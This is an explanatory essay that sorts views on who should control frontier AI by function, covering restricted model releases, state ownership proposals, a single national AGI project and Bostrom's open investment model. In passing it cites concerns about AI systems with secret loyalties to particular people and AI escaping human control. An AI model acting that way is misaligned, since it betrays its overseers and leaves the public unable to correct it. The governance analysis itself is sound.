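# Who Should Control Frontier AI? Classifying Positions by the Answer

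## What it means to entrust frontier AI to someone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies train these systems, which can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks for users. Politicians, company heads, researchers and campaigners disagree about which kind of body they would trust with these systems, and their positions can be sorted by which one they choose.

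The term "frontier AI" is relative. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company was offering security teams Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Entrusting frontier AI to someone therefore means giving them a continuing role, because the systems change every few months.

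A law needs a more precise threshold than "most capable". Anthropic (2026) proposes a framework for legislators that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capability may make more sense.

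Most people who say whom they would trust give one of five answers:

- National governments should take charge, because a technology this dangerous belongs under public authority. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and refuses to leave it with "oligarchs".
- Private firms should keep it, without central management by the state. Adam Thierer makes this case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he treats calls for public control of AI as the latest round of a demand that every major technology has met.
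- An international institution should oversee it, because its effects cross borders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to models and markets as its leverage, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* (2026).
- A multistakeholder body should oversee it, so that firms and other non-state parties share in the decisions. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, made the best-known recent proposal of this type: the head of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that industry pays for and the US government supervises.
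- Decentralized open communities should have it, which means that developers publish their models for anyone to run and modify. The policy writer Ben Brooks warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls could create a digital feudalism.

The labels are approximate. Altman's forum would have international reach, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all want the United States to set its terms. Political theorist Hélène Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments, which fits none of the five answers well. Some people would not entrust frontier AI to anyone.

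### Present, preferred and predicted holders

A holder is any body that has, or would receive, part of the control over frontier AI. People arguing about control often conflate three questions: who holds it now, who should hold it, and who is likely to hold it.

Three largely compatible accounts describe a mixture of company and government control today, in which companies make the everyday decisions and the US government occasionally steps in with an order or a request. Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes a handful of executives and officials making the decisions in private, without political accountability. James Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, puts more weight on the companies. At a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, their executives signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own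 boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. But in June the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. Tsiporah Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, reads that order as a sign that the US government now treats frontier models as strategic assets under its authority.

None of this settles who should control frontier AI. In a 2026 encyclical that Fried quotes, Pope Leo XIV wants to discredit "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern." The pope had private companies in mind, but his caution applies equally to states. Washington's ability to switch off a model in June does not prove that it should have that power.

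Predictions are a third matter, and they have changed quickly. In July 2026 a forecaster had reason to expect an industry-funded inspector. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal with the same design. By the end of September the White House had endorsed audits by company boards. A forecaster could update their prediction over those ten weeks without changing their view of who should control frontier AI.

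A person can consistently believe that companies control frontier AI today, that the US government will probably take it over in a crisis, and that an international institution ought to control it. Only the last belief is about who should control it. Positions can be hard to classify because a sentence such as "the state will end up running AI" can be a forecast, a warning or a recommendation, and writers do not always say which they mean.

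### The six functions of control

A clear preference can still mislead, because control is a bundle of separate powers. Six of them matter here.

| Function | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Owning | Hold legal title to the developer or the model, with the right to appoint managers, to sell, and to keep the profit |
| Developing | Choose what to train and how, and carry out the training |
| Deciding release and use | Choose whether a finished model leaves the developer, who may run it, on what terms and for what purposes |
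| Making rules | Set general requirements that apply to every developer or user of a given kind |
| Inspecting and stopping | Examine a particular model or developer from outside, and order a release halted, narrowed or reversed |
| Distributing the gains | Decide who receives the income and other benefits, beyond what ownership and prices already assign |

A government can own part of an AI company without developing the AI itself. In June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take direct equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A minority stake would make the state a part-owner but leave the training to the company's staff, so it falls well short of nationalization. The same article describes a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, which would use ownership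 to distribute gains. A legislature can also distribute gains without owning anything, by taxing AI companies and paying out the proceeds.

A rule covers a class of models or developers, most of which do not exist when the legislator writes it, while a release decision concerns one model on one date. Rules and release decisions can conflict, and the strict terms a company sets for its own model do not bind its competitors.

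Inspecting and stopping share a row because an inspector who has no way to get a developer stopped has little power over it. They are still separate powers, and current proposals differ on whether inspection should come with the power to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, under which the outside evaluator cannot block a deployment, with Anthropic's, under which the government can block or reverse one. The power to stop can also be divided, as in one option in Anthropic's framework that would let an agency act only by suing the developer, leaving the decision to a court.

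### Why firms can build what governments control

"Firms should build it" and "governments should control it" conflict only if they refer to the same function. Amodei holds both views. His June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to airplanes, which private manufacturers build and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies. Under his plan, companies would still own and train the models. A qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

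Much of the public disagreement among company heads shrinks when each function is considered separately. The Next Web reports that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body that sets standards and can restrict dangerous models. All three would leave development with companies. They differ over who should stop dangerous models, and how firmly. Hassabis models his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would at first share models with the proposed body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The five answers place the three men in different camps even though they agree on who should develop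 frontier AI.

Positions really conflict when they disagree about the same function, such as ownership or use. Ackerman would take ownership from the companies and Thierer would not, and dividing the functions among different parties would not resolve that disagreement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was only about use. According to Fried, the Pentagon asked for Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

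A skeptic can object, with some reason, that the separation is too neat, since whoever can stop a release can bargain for everything else. Washington lifted its June restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to government access to future models before their release. If so, the government used its power to stop releases to gain a power to inspect models. Contracts can have a similar effect. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, says that "regulating by contract" hands great power to whichever agency negotiates the terms, which then become the administration's policy in practice. Amodei tries to contain the problem by limiting the blocking power to the four named risks and adding protections against political favoritism. The two slogans are compatible as a design only if those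 limits hold, and whether they would hold against a determined government is an open question.

### Claude Mythos Preview, function by function

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test of the scheme because people loosely describe it as a company controlling frontier AI. That description is accurate for most of the functions.

Anthropic developed and owned the model. It began using an early version internally on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Other organizations later gained access through Anthropic's interface or three cloud platforms, so they could use the model but owned no share of it.

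Anthropic also decided who could use the model and for what. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for defensive security work. No agency picked the recipients. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) that its decision against general availability did not stem from its safety policy, which is itself voluntary.

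For a time the US government was one more applicant for access. Nine days after the announcement, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described White House talks about using the model in federal agencies while the administration was still trying to blacklist the company. The government soon wanted a say over other recipients too. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, it told Anthropic that it opposed adding roughly 70 organizations, which would have brought the total to about 120. It cited security and a shortage of computing power; Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the admission of about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, after what the company called several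 weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. The choice formally remained Anthropic's, but outsiders cannot tell how much the White House shaped it.

There was little rule-making. Anthropic wrote the usage policy and the security requirements that partners had to meet. State legislators had made some general rules, such as California's 2025 law on transparency about safety practices, SB 53, but such rules cover what a developer discloses and let it choose its users.

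Anthropic shared inspection more widely than any other function. It gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organizations. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that this attack would take a human 20 hours. It ended its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, with security advice for organizations and did not rule on whether Anthropic should release the model.

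In April, Anthropic seemed to be the only party that could stop anything. But on June 12 the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the successor model, Mythos 5, and to Fable 5, a version with tighter safeguards for the general public. Anthropic couldn't filter its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a security adviser said the halt would cut short a period of experiment for companies that had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defenses. The government already had the power to stop access in April, but nobody had yet used it on a frontier model. That is a reason to look for holders of such power in the law as well as in the news.

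Anthropic decided who received the gains. It committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. The wider public benefited indirectly, by using software that the partners repaired. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

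The case also gives a different answer to each of the three questions about holders. Anthropic was the main present holder. The company suggested an independent body, bringing together private and public organizations, as a preferred home for such work in the medium term. In June, it predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models of this class and could release them without safeguards, in which case no single body would decide who got access.

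### A published classification

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), researchers at the American policy research institute RAND, published a classification of the same kind in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They built it for a survey of the US public and sorted proposals into six organizational forms. For each form they asked about "operator control", meaning who would have permission to run and deploy the most capable models.

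| Form in the RAND taxonomy | Who could run the most capable models | Nearest of the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| National government | License holders, such as public laboratories, contracted firms and some universities | National governments |
| Foreign government | Organizations that a foreign regulator registers and audits | National governments |
| Multinational organization | Operators that meet criteria set by several states, or a jointly funded research center | International institutions |
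| Public-private partnership | Consortia of companies, universities and public laboratories | Multistakeholder bodies, in part |
| Private industry | Firms that follow voluntary industry standards | Private firms |
| Minimal or no oversight | Anyone with the computing power, the model weights and the skill | Decentralized open communities, by default |

The match with the five answers is close but imperfect. Separating the home government from foreign ones makes sense for a survey of Americans, who may trust their own government and distrust China's. A public-private partnership overlaps with a multistakeholder body but isn't the same, since a government and a few firms can divide the functions by contract and exclude researchers and civil society.

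The taxonomy's larger gap concerns open communities. Its only category for them is "minimal or no oversight", where open-source release appears as a safety concern because it multiplies the number of possible operators. This treats a technology in many hands as ungoverned. Some advocates of openness would accept that description, but others expect communities to set norms and check one another's work, and the taxonomy has no category for that view. "Minimal or no oversight" also includes people with a different aim. Sargent and colleagues cite an earlier book by Thierer there, although someone can want companies free from government control without wanting model weights published.

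Operator control is close to a single function, deciding release and use. The researchers deliberately left out which powers a regime would have, reasonably arguing that the public has views about institutions before mechanisms. The omission is a bigger problem for sorting expert positions, because Amodei's plan and Ackerman's would both count as national government, though one leaves the companies in private hands and the other takes them over.

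## National governments

People who give this answer would entrust frontier AI to a state, acting through its president, legislature or agencies. Nearly everyone accepts that AI companies must obey some laws, so support for regulation alone doesn't place a person here. The positions in this group range from giving a government the power to overrule a developer about a particular model to having it own and run the developers.

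### Degrees of state control

Supporters of state control have at least five arrangements in mind, and each gives the state a different set of functions.

| Degree | What the state does | Functions it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and regulation | Sets conditions for training or release, and can refuse approval | Making rules; inspecting and stopping |
| Equity stake | Holds shares in developers | Part of owning and of distributing the gains; any further say depends on voting rights |
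| Public-private partnership | Divides the work with firms by contract or law | Whatever the contract assigns, often some say over development and use |
| Centralized project | Replaces competing developers with one effort under one authority | Developing; deciding release and use |
| Nationalization | Takes ownership and direction of the firms | Owning, developing, deciding release and use, distributing the gains |

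The order of the rows does not indicate how much control a government has. A licensing agency that can block a release has more control over frontier AI than a government with a tenth of the shares and no seat on the board. The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Most of what American politicians proposed in 2026 was not nationalization, though commentators still tend to use that word for any public shareholding. Mike Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026), for example, uses "nationalize" for a plan to take ownership stakes in AI companies.

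The Defense Production Act of 1950 is usually proposed as the legal basis for a centralized project. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other work. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could use the act far more aggressively by giving one AI project first claim on the country's chips. But the act's general power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. A president could perhaps assemble a centralized project out of contracts and priority orders, but outright nationalization would probably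 need a new law.

### The Manhattan Project model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a centralized project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. He doubts that any startup can handle superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and compares relying on one to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. The state would not have to confiscate anything, since companies might join more or less voluntarily, through something like defense contracts. A core team of researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner mostly forecasts this project, but he also argues that it is necessary, so he belongs under this answer as well as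 among those who only expect it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and for giving the supplies they would need the highest priority rating under Defense Production Act rules.

The Manhattan Project nationalized very little. The Army directed it and the Treasury paid for it, but DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. Two people who both want "a Manhattan Project for AI" may therefore disagree about whether OpenAI should remain privately owned.

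### The argument, premise by premise

The case for putting frontier AI under a single national project rests on three premises:

1. Frontier AI will decide which countries are secure.
2. Only states are accountable to the public for power of that kind.
3. One project would be easier to protect from theft than several companies, and would have no domestic competitors to race.

Frontier AI clearly matters to national security, since one company's model found thousands of serious flaws in important software over the past year. But a government can get the technology it needs from private companies, which already build American fighter jets and launch American spy satellites. Frontier models are also general tools, and most of their users are writing code or asking about their health. A state that took over development for security reasons would have to supply a basic input to the whole economy,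 a job that has little to do with defense.

If the technology is decisive, every other government has a reason to fear the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for superintelligence.

The accountability premise is appealing because voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI, and courts and legislatures can demand explanations from an agency in ways that a company's customers can't. But this accountability depends on people knowing what the agency is doing, and a security project works in secret. Harry Truman, who had led an investigation into war spending as a senator, received a full briefing on the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945. A government that owns the leading developer also has to regulate itself, whereas if a company develops a model and an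 agency inspects it, at least two organizations have to fail before a dangerous model gets out.

These two premises, even if true, don't fully support the conclusion. A licensing agency with the power to stop a release would partly address the security worry and be as accountable as any other public body. The argument for a single project over such an agency depends on the premise about theft and racing.

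### Hadshar and Davidson on a single project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson test that premise in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They ask how racing, information security and the concentration of power would differ between a world with one Western AGI project and a world with several. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

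Hadshar and Davidson worry about racing because a developer that fears losing has less time for safety work. It is also less able to pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, when they think a pause would be most valuable. Merging the Western projects would end competition among Western companies almost by definition, but they expect a smaller benefit than this suggests. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow a race among several companies without merging them. Some competition also improves safety, because it gives companies reason to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

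Centralization could either ease or intensify the race with China, depending on how it changes the American lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Pooling all Western computing power should speed up American development and so make a later pause easier, but China might respond by pooling its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 48. If centralizing cut the American time to 30 months and China did not react, the lead would grow from 12 months to 18. If China also centralized and cut its time to 40 months, the lead would instead shrink to 10.

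Other effects work against a longer lead. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. It might provoke China into trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead it was.

On information security, Hadshar and Davidson start from the common view that one project is easier to defend. It has fewer separate security systems to fail, more money, and closer access to the government's own expertise. They then give reasons for doubt:

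- A single national project is a more attractive target, so attacks on it might be more serious and come earlier, before its defenses were ready.
- The government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.
- Some weaknesses grow with size. A project with more staff and buildings than all the separate companies together could be easier to get into.

They distinguish between kinds of attackers, which the usual argument does not. Centralizing would probably help keep dangerous models from terrorists and small states, since fewer groups will be capable of theft if it becomes harder. But it might do little to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have a stronger motive than before. This is awkward for anyone who supports a national project mainly because of Chinese espionage.

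Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single AI project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and it would remove the rivals with the technical skill and incentive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply and quickly, so people outside the project would fall further behind those inside. It would also grow closer to the government, since a president can work much more closely with one project than with five. In the extreme case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. Hadshar and Davidson also worry about AI systems with secret loyalties to particular people, which fewer independent experts would be able to detect.

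The law could limit some of this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by barring the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a government could reverse these limits, whereas competing companies keep each other in check because their survival depends on it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough, and they had not seen a plan that answered this.

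Their best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", but they acknowledge they could be wrong if only a single project can be secure enough, or if China lacks the chips to respond. The guess also depends on the estimated chance that AI escapes human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below 10%, and note that many people put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50% and believes centralizing would allow more time for safety could accept everything they say about dictatorship and still want one project.

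Events have weakened another part of Hadshar and Davidson's case. In 2024 they thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing among Western companies. By the fall of 2026 the White House had chosen a voluntary accord in which the companies police themselves. The alternative to a centralized project is then a set of lightly regulated competitors, which makes centralizing look better. But the same government might not design a single project well. Hadshar and Davidson expect good regulation of several companies and a good centralized project to be likely under the same conditions, because both require a competent government.

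They also reject the claim that centralization is inevitable. Rising training costs favor fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. A leader whose AI improved itself might get far ahead of its rivals. Regulators could limit that lead by requiring the leader to sell access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. National security concerns will lead the government to get involved, but it can do so through defense contracts and partnerships.

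Two proposals fall between the usual positions. In the first, a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. In the second, several companies would continue to develop models but would need a central body's approval to train anything much more capable. Both plans centralize one or two functions and leave the rest to companies. A label such as "Manhattan Project" doesn't show which functions a plan would centralize.

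### The American ownership debate of 2026

American politicians argued about AI ownership in 2026, mostly over money, and hardly any of them proposed merging the developers. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, made the moral case that the wealth AI generates should benefit everyone because people's collective knowledge made AI possible.

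His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. According to Roll Call (2026), it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. The official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, extends the tax to new companies once they reach that size. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that the bill would cover data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as model developers. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI.

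Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion. According to Newsday, a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The dividend would total $350 billion, shared among about 340 million people. These payments would use up nearly all of it, leaving little for the education, health care and housing that the bill is also meant to fund. The fund's value also depends on share prices, so a fall in AI stocks would shrink it.

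The bill is hard to classify because it goes beyond sharing wealth. A seven-person commission, which the president would nominate and the Senate confirm, would vote the public's shares and could use them to block decisions it considered harmful. Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). His staff told the Associated Press that he chose 50% so that the public would have decision-making power (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*).

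If each share carries one vote, the commission's half of the votes could defeat any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one against united private shareholders, so it would have little power to direct the company. Even its power to block would be indirect, because shareholders vote on directors and mergers but seldom on whether to release a product. The bill therefore falls just short of nationalization, though a commission with a few private allies could win the majority it needs for control.

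Owning shares in AI companies also gives the public two conflicting interests. A commission that delayed a dangerous model would reduce the value of its own fund and perhaps everyone's next payment, a problem that a regulator without shares doesn't have.

President Trump's version is much vaguer. In June 2026 he said he wanted to make the American people "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). When reporters pointed out the resemblance to Sanders's plan, Trump replied that his voters and Sanders's were not far apart on economics. His model is Intel, whose shares he cites as a profitable investment. A stake on Intel's terms would give the state part of the ownership and gains, and almost nothing else. Trump has not said what voting rights he would want in an AI company, and those rights would determine whether his partnership was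 an investment or a form of control.

Sam Altman told Sanders in a private meeting that he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies, but could not support 50%. A month later the Financial Times reported that he was suggesting that each leading developer contribute 5% to US sovereign funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At Sanders's valuations, and with his long list of companies, 5% would be worth $700 billion, and a 5% dividend would pay each American about $100 per year. Altman's plan covers fewer companies, so it would pay less. The companies would still make all the decisions they make now. The plan might strengthen their position, since a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to protect them.

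Opposition came from the right as well as from the industry. David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI adviser, warned of "Central Government AI". *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), in the conservative magazine The New American, objects that stakes would concentrate still more power in Washington. This is close to Hadshar and Davidson's worry, though they were writing about a single merged project. A 5% stake without votes would hardly create such a project, and the objection is much stronger against Sanders's blocking power. It also competes with another complaint on the right, made by Steve Bannon's *War Room* program, which attacks AI companies because a few unelected technologists hold so much power. Someone who fears both Washington and the companies still has to say who should hold that power. Thierer, at the R Street Institute,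 does say who, and rejects government ownership whether its advocates justify it by safety, jobs or shared wealth.

Only Spencer Ackerman proposes taking the companies away from their owners, by nationalizing them. He distrusts those owners, and cites a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators could block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't legalize the harm below it. It is harder to dismiss his broader complaint that outsiders can't see into the laboratories, and so can't tell whether the companies' warnings of catastrophe are sincere or a way to impress investors. Public ownership would help only if the government were more open than the companies, but for those who want a national project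 on security grounds, secrecy is one of its main attractions.

| Position | What the state would gain | What the companies would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half of ownership, votes to block decisions, a large fund to distribute | Development, and release unless the commission objects |
| Trump | A minority share of ownership and gains, on terms he has not stated | Probably all decisions about models |
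| Altman | About 5% of ownership and the income from it | All decisions about models |
| Ackerman | Ownership, and with it development, release and the gains | Whatever the state delegates |

Nationalization, the most radical option, lost its most powerful potential sponsor on September 28, when Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier laboratories. Asked about taking shares in them, he replied "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5% in July, while Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress when he released it in June.

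By the start of November, fear of an AI bubble had started a debate about bailouts, as Kyrylenko reports. This gave people another reason to discuss public stakes in AI companies. In a bailout, the public would acquire shares in failing companies and take on losses, whereas Sanders and Altman had promised gains. The administration had already considered taking over the airline Spirit to rescue it, but the deal fell through and the airline closed. If AI companies ever needed such a rescue, the state could become an owner without anyone having decided that it should control frontier AI.

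### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's main institutional step in the fall was a task force, which involved no ownership. He announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on October 4, 2026, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among the members Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The task force reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

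The force's task is to coordinate federal policy so that the United States keeps its lead and Americans benefit, though its name suggests a centralized project. The announcement gave it no power to license, inspect or stop a model. It is to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and the AI companies. Its members have their own powers, however. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies, and the Pentagon can decide what to buy. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the group suggests that the White House sees frontier AI largely as a security matter. So far, the companies still control their models, and the government is organizing itself to deal with them. A later president who wanted more control could build on the force, because it puts the relevant officials under one chair with direct access to the president.

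### Which government?

People who say that national governments should control frontier AI may mean states in general or one particular state. Most American advocates of a national project mean the United States, because they want it to have AGI before China does. Any state can make the same argument from security, including China, though it would alarm these advocates if China did. The argument from accountability supports control only by states whose citizens can remove their leaders, and even those leaders are not accountable to people in other countries.

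In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, so a hospital or bank in Europe could lose access because of a government that Europeans had no vote in. Most countries have no frontier developer for their government to take over. People there who choose national governments may mean that their state should regulate foreign models at home, that it should join with others to build one, or that they would tolerate US control. A classification should therefore record the country along with the answer.

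China's government has wide powers over the country's AI developers. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the content must uphold "core socialist values". The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing how models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others answered politically sensitive questions. The state can also exert control through ownership. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Intel stake was ten times as large but brought no board seat, so the size of a stake is a poor measure of control.

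There is also evidence of less formal pressure. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, which would keep people with valuable knowledge in the country. Such reports are harder to verify than published rules, and they don't show how often officials direct what a laboratory trains.

China's published rules leave companies considerable freedom. They exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they affect release much more than research. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot own and train many of China's leading models, and compete with each other. On the public record, the Chinese state makes the rules and decides what reaches the Chinese public, but it has not merged the country's developers into a single project. Hadshar and Davidson fear that an American merger would provoke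 it to do so.

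## Private firms

People who give this answer want companies to own frontier AI, develop it and decide who may use it. They oppose the government owning the developers or directing their work. Hardly any of them want companies to be exempt from the law. Private developers already have to obey contract, tax and export rules and can be sued for harm their products cause, and most advocates accept some further regulation.

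This answer overlaps with state control when a government can block the release of a model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would allow such blocks in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), while Adam Thierer's R Street Institute essay treats licensing as a threat to innovation. Both positions belong here because they would leave ownership and development with companies. The White House accord of September 2026 is a more limited version of the same answer, and someone can support private ownership while thinking the accord far too weak.

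### Open global investment

Bostrom gives the most detailed design for private control. In his "open global investment" model, companies develop AGI, people and institutions worldwide can buy shares in them, and the host government sets rules while promising not to seize the companies. He calls the model very imperfect and compares it with alternatives he thinks could actually happen, especially if AGI is close. It would need no new kind of institution, since property and company law already exist and powerful people already have reasons to uphold them. He therefore prefers it to a joint international project, which would need a treaty.

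Bostrom's main example is "AGI Corp", an American company listed on the stock market. Individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds would buy its shares. Foreign governments could buy them too, even rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in AGI Corp would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He expects that China would still pursue its own projects, but with somewhat less urgency.

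The shares would come in classes that separate votes from profits. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and founders could receive Class C. If 90 of every 100 shares are Class A, 9 are Class B and 1 is Class C, and all earn the same profit, the votes total 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180. Class C holders then have about 85% of the votes and 1% of the profits. Bostrom would rather spread both votes and profits widely, and he doesn't insist on his numbers. But the structure would let a company share its profits with the world while a few people kept control. Alphabet and Meta already work roughly like this, since anyone can buy their shares but a few people hold the controlling stakes.

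Investors would buy only if they expected to keep what they bought. An AGI company would be a tempting target for a government, with enormous profits, few employees and perhaps the blame for mass unemployment. Bostrom suggests several protections:

- Officials could promise not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively, ideally in laws or treaties.
- The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign companies and put data centers abroad, so that no single government could seize everything.
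- Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.
- Foreign countries could hold keys to a remote switch. If nine countries each had a key, for example, American data centers might run only while at least four of the nine kept sending signed messages. Any six countries could then stop the data centers, but five could not.

A government is least likely to accept the protections that would constrain it most. One that cut off foreigners' access to two models in June would be unlikely to let six foreign governments switch off American data centers. Keeping model weights in many countries would also give thieves more places to steal them from. The most realistic protection is the political one, which works by giving powerful people something to lose.

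Bostrom calls government rules "the other half of the picture", alongside ownership, and he gives the host government a lot of power. It could set safety standards, ban a product, vet technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met its conditions. Other countries would regulate how people used the products within their borders. Either the company or the host government could therefore block a project, whereas a nationalized project needs only the government's approval.

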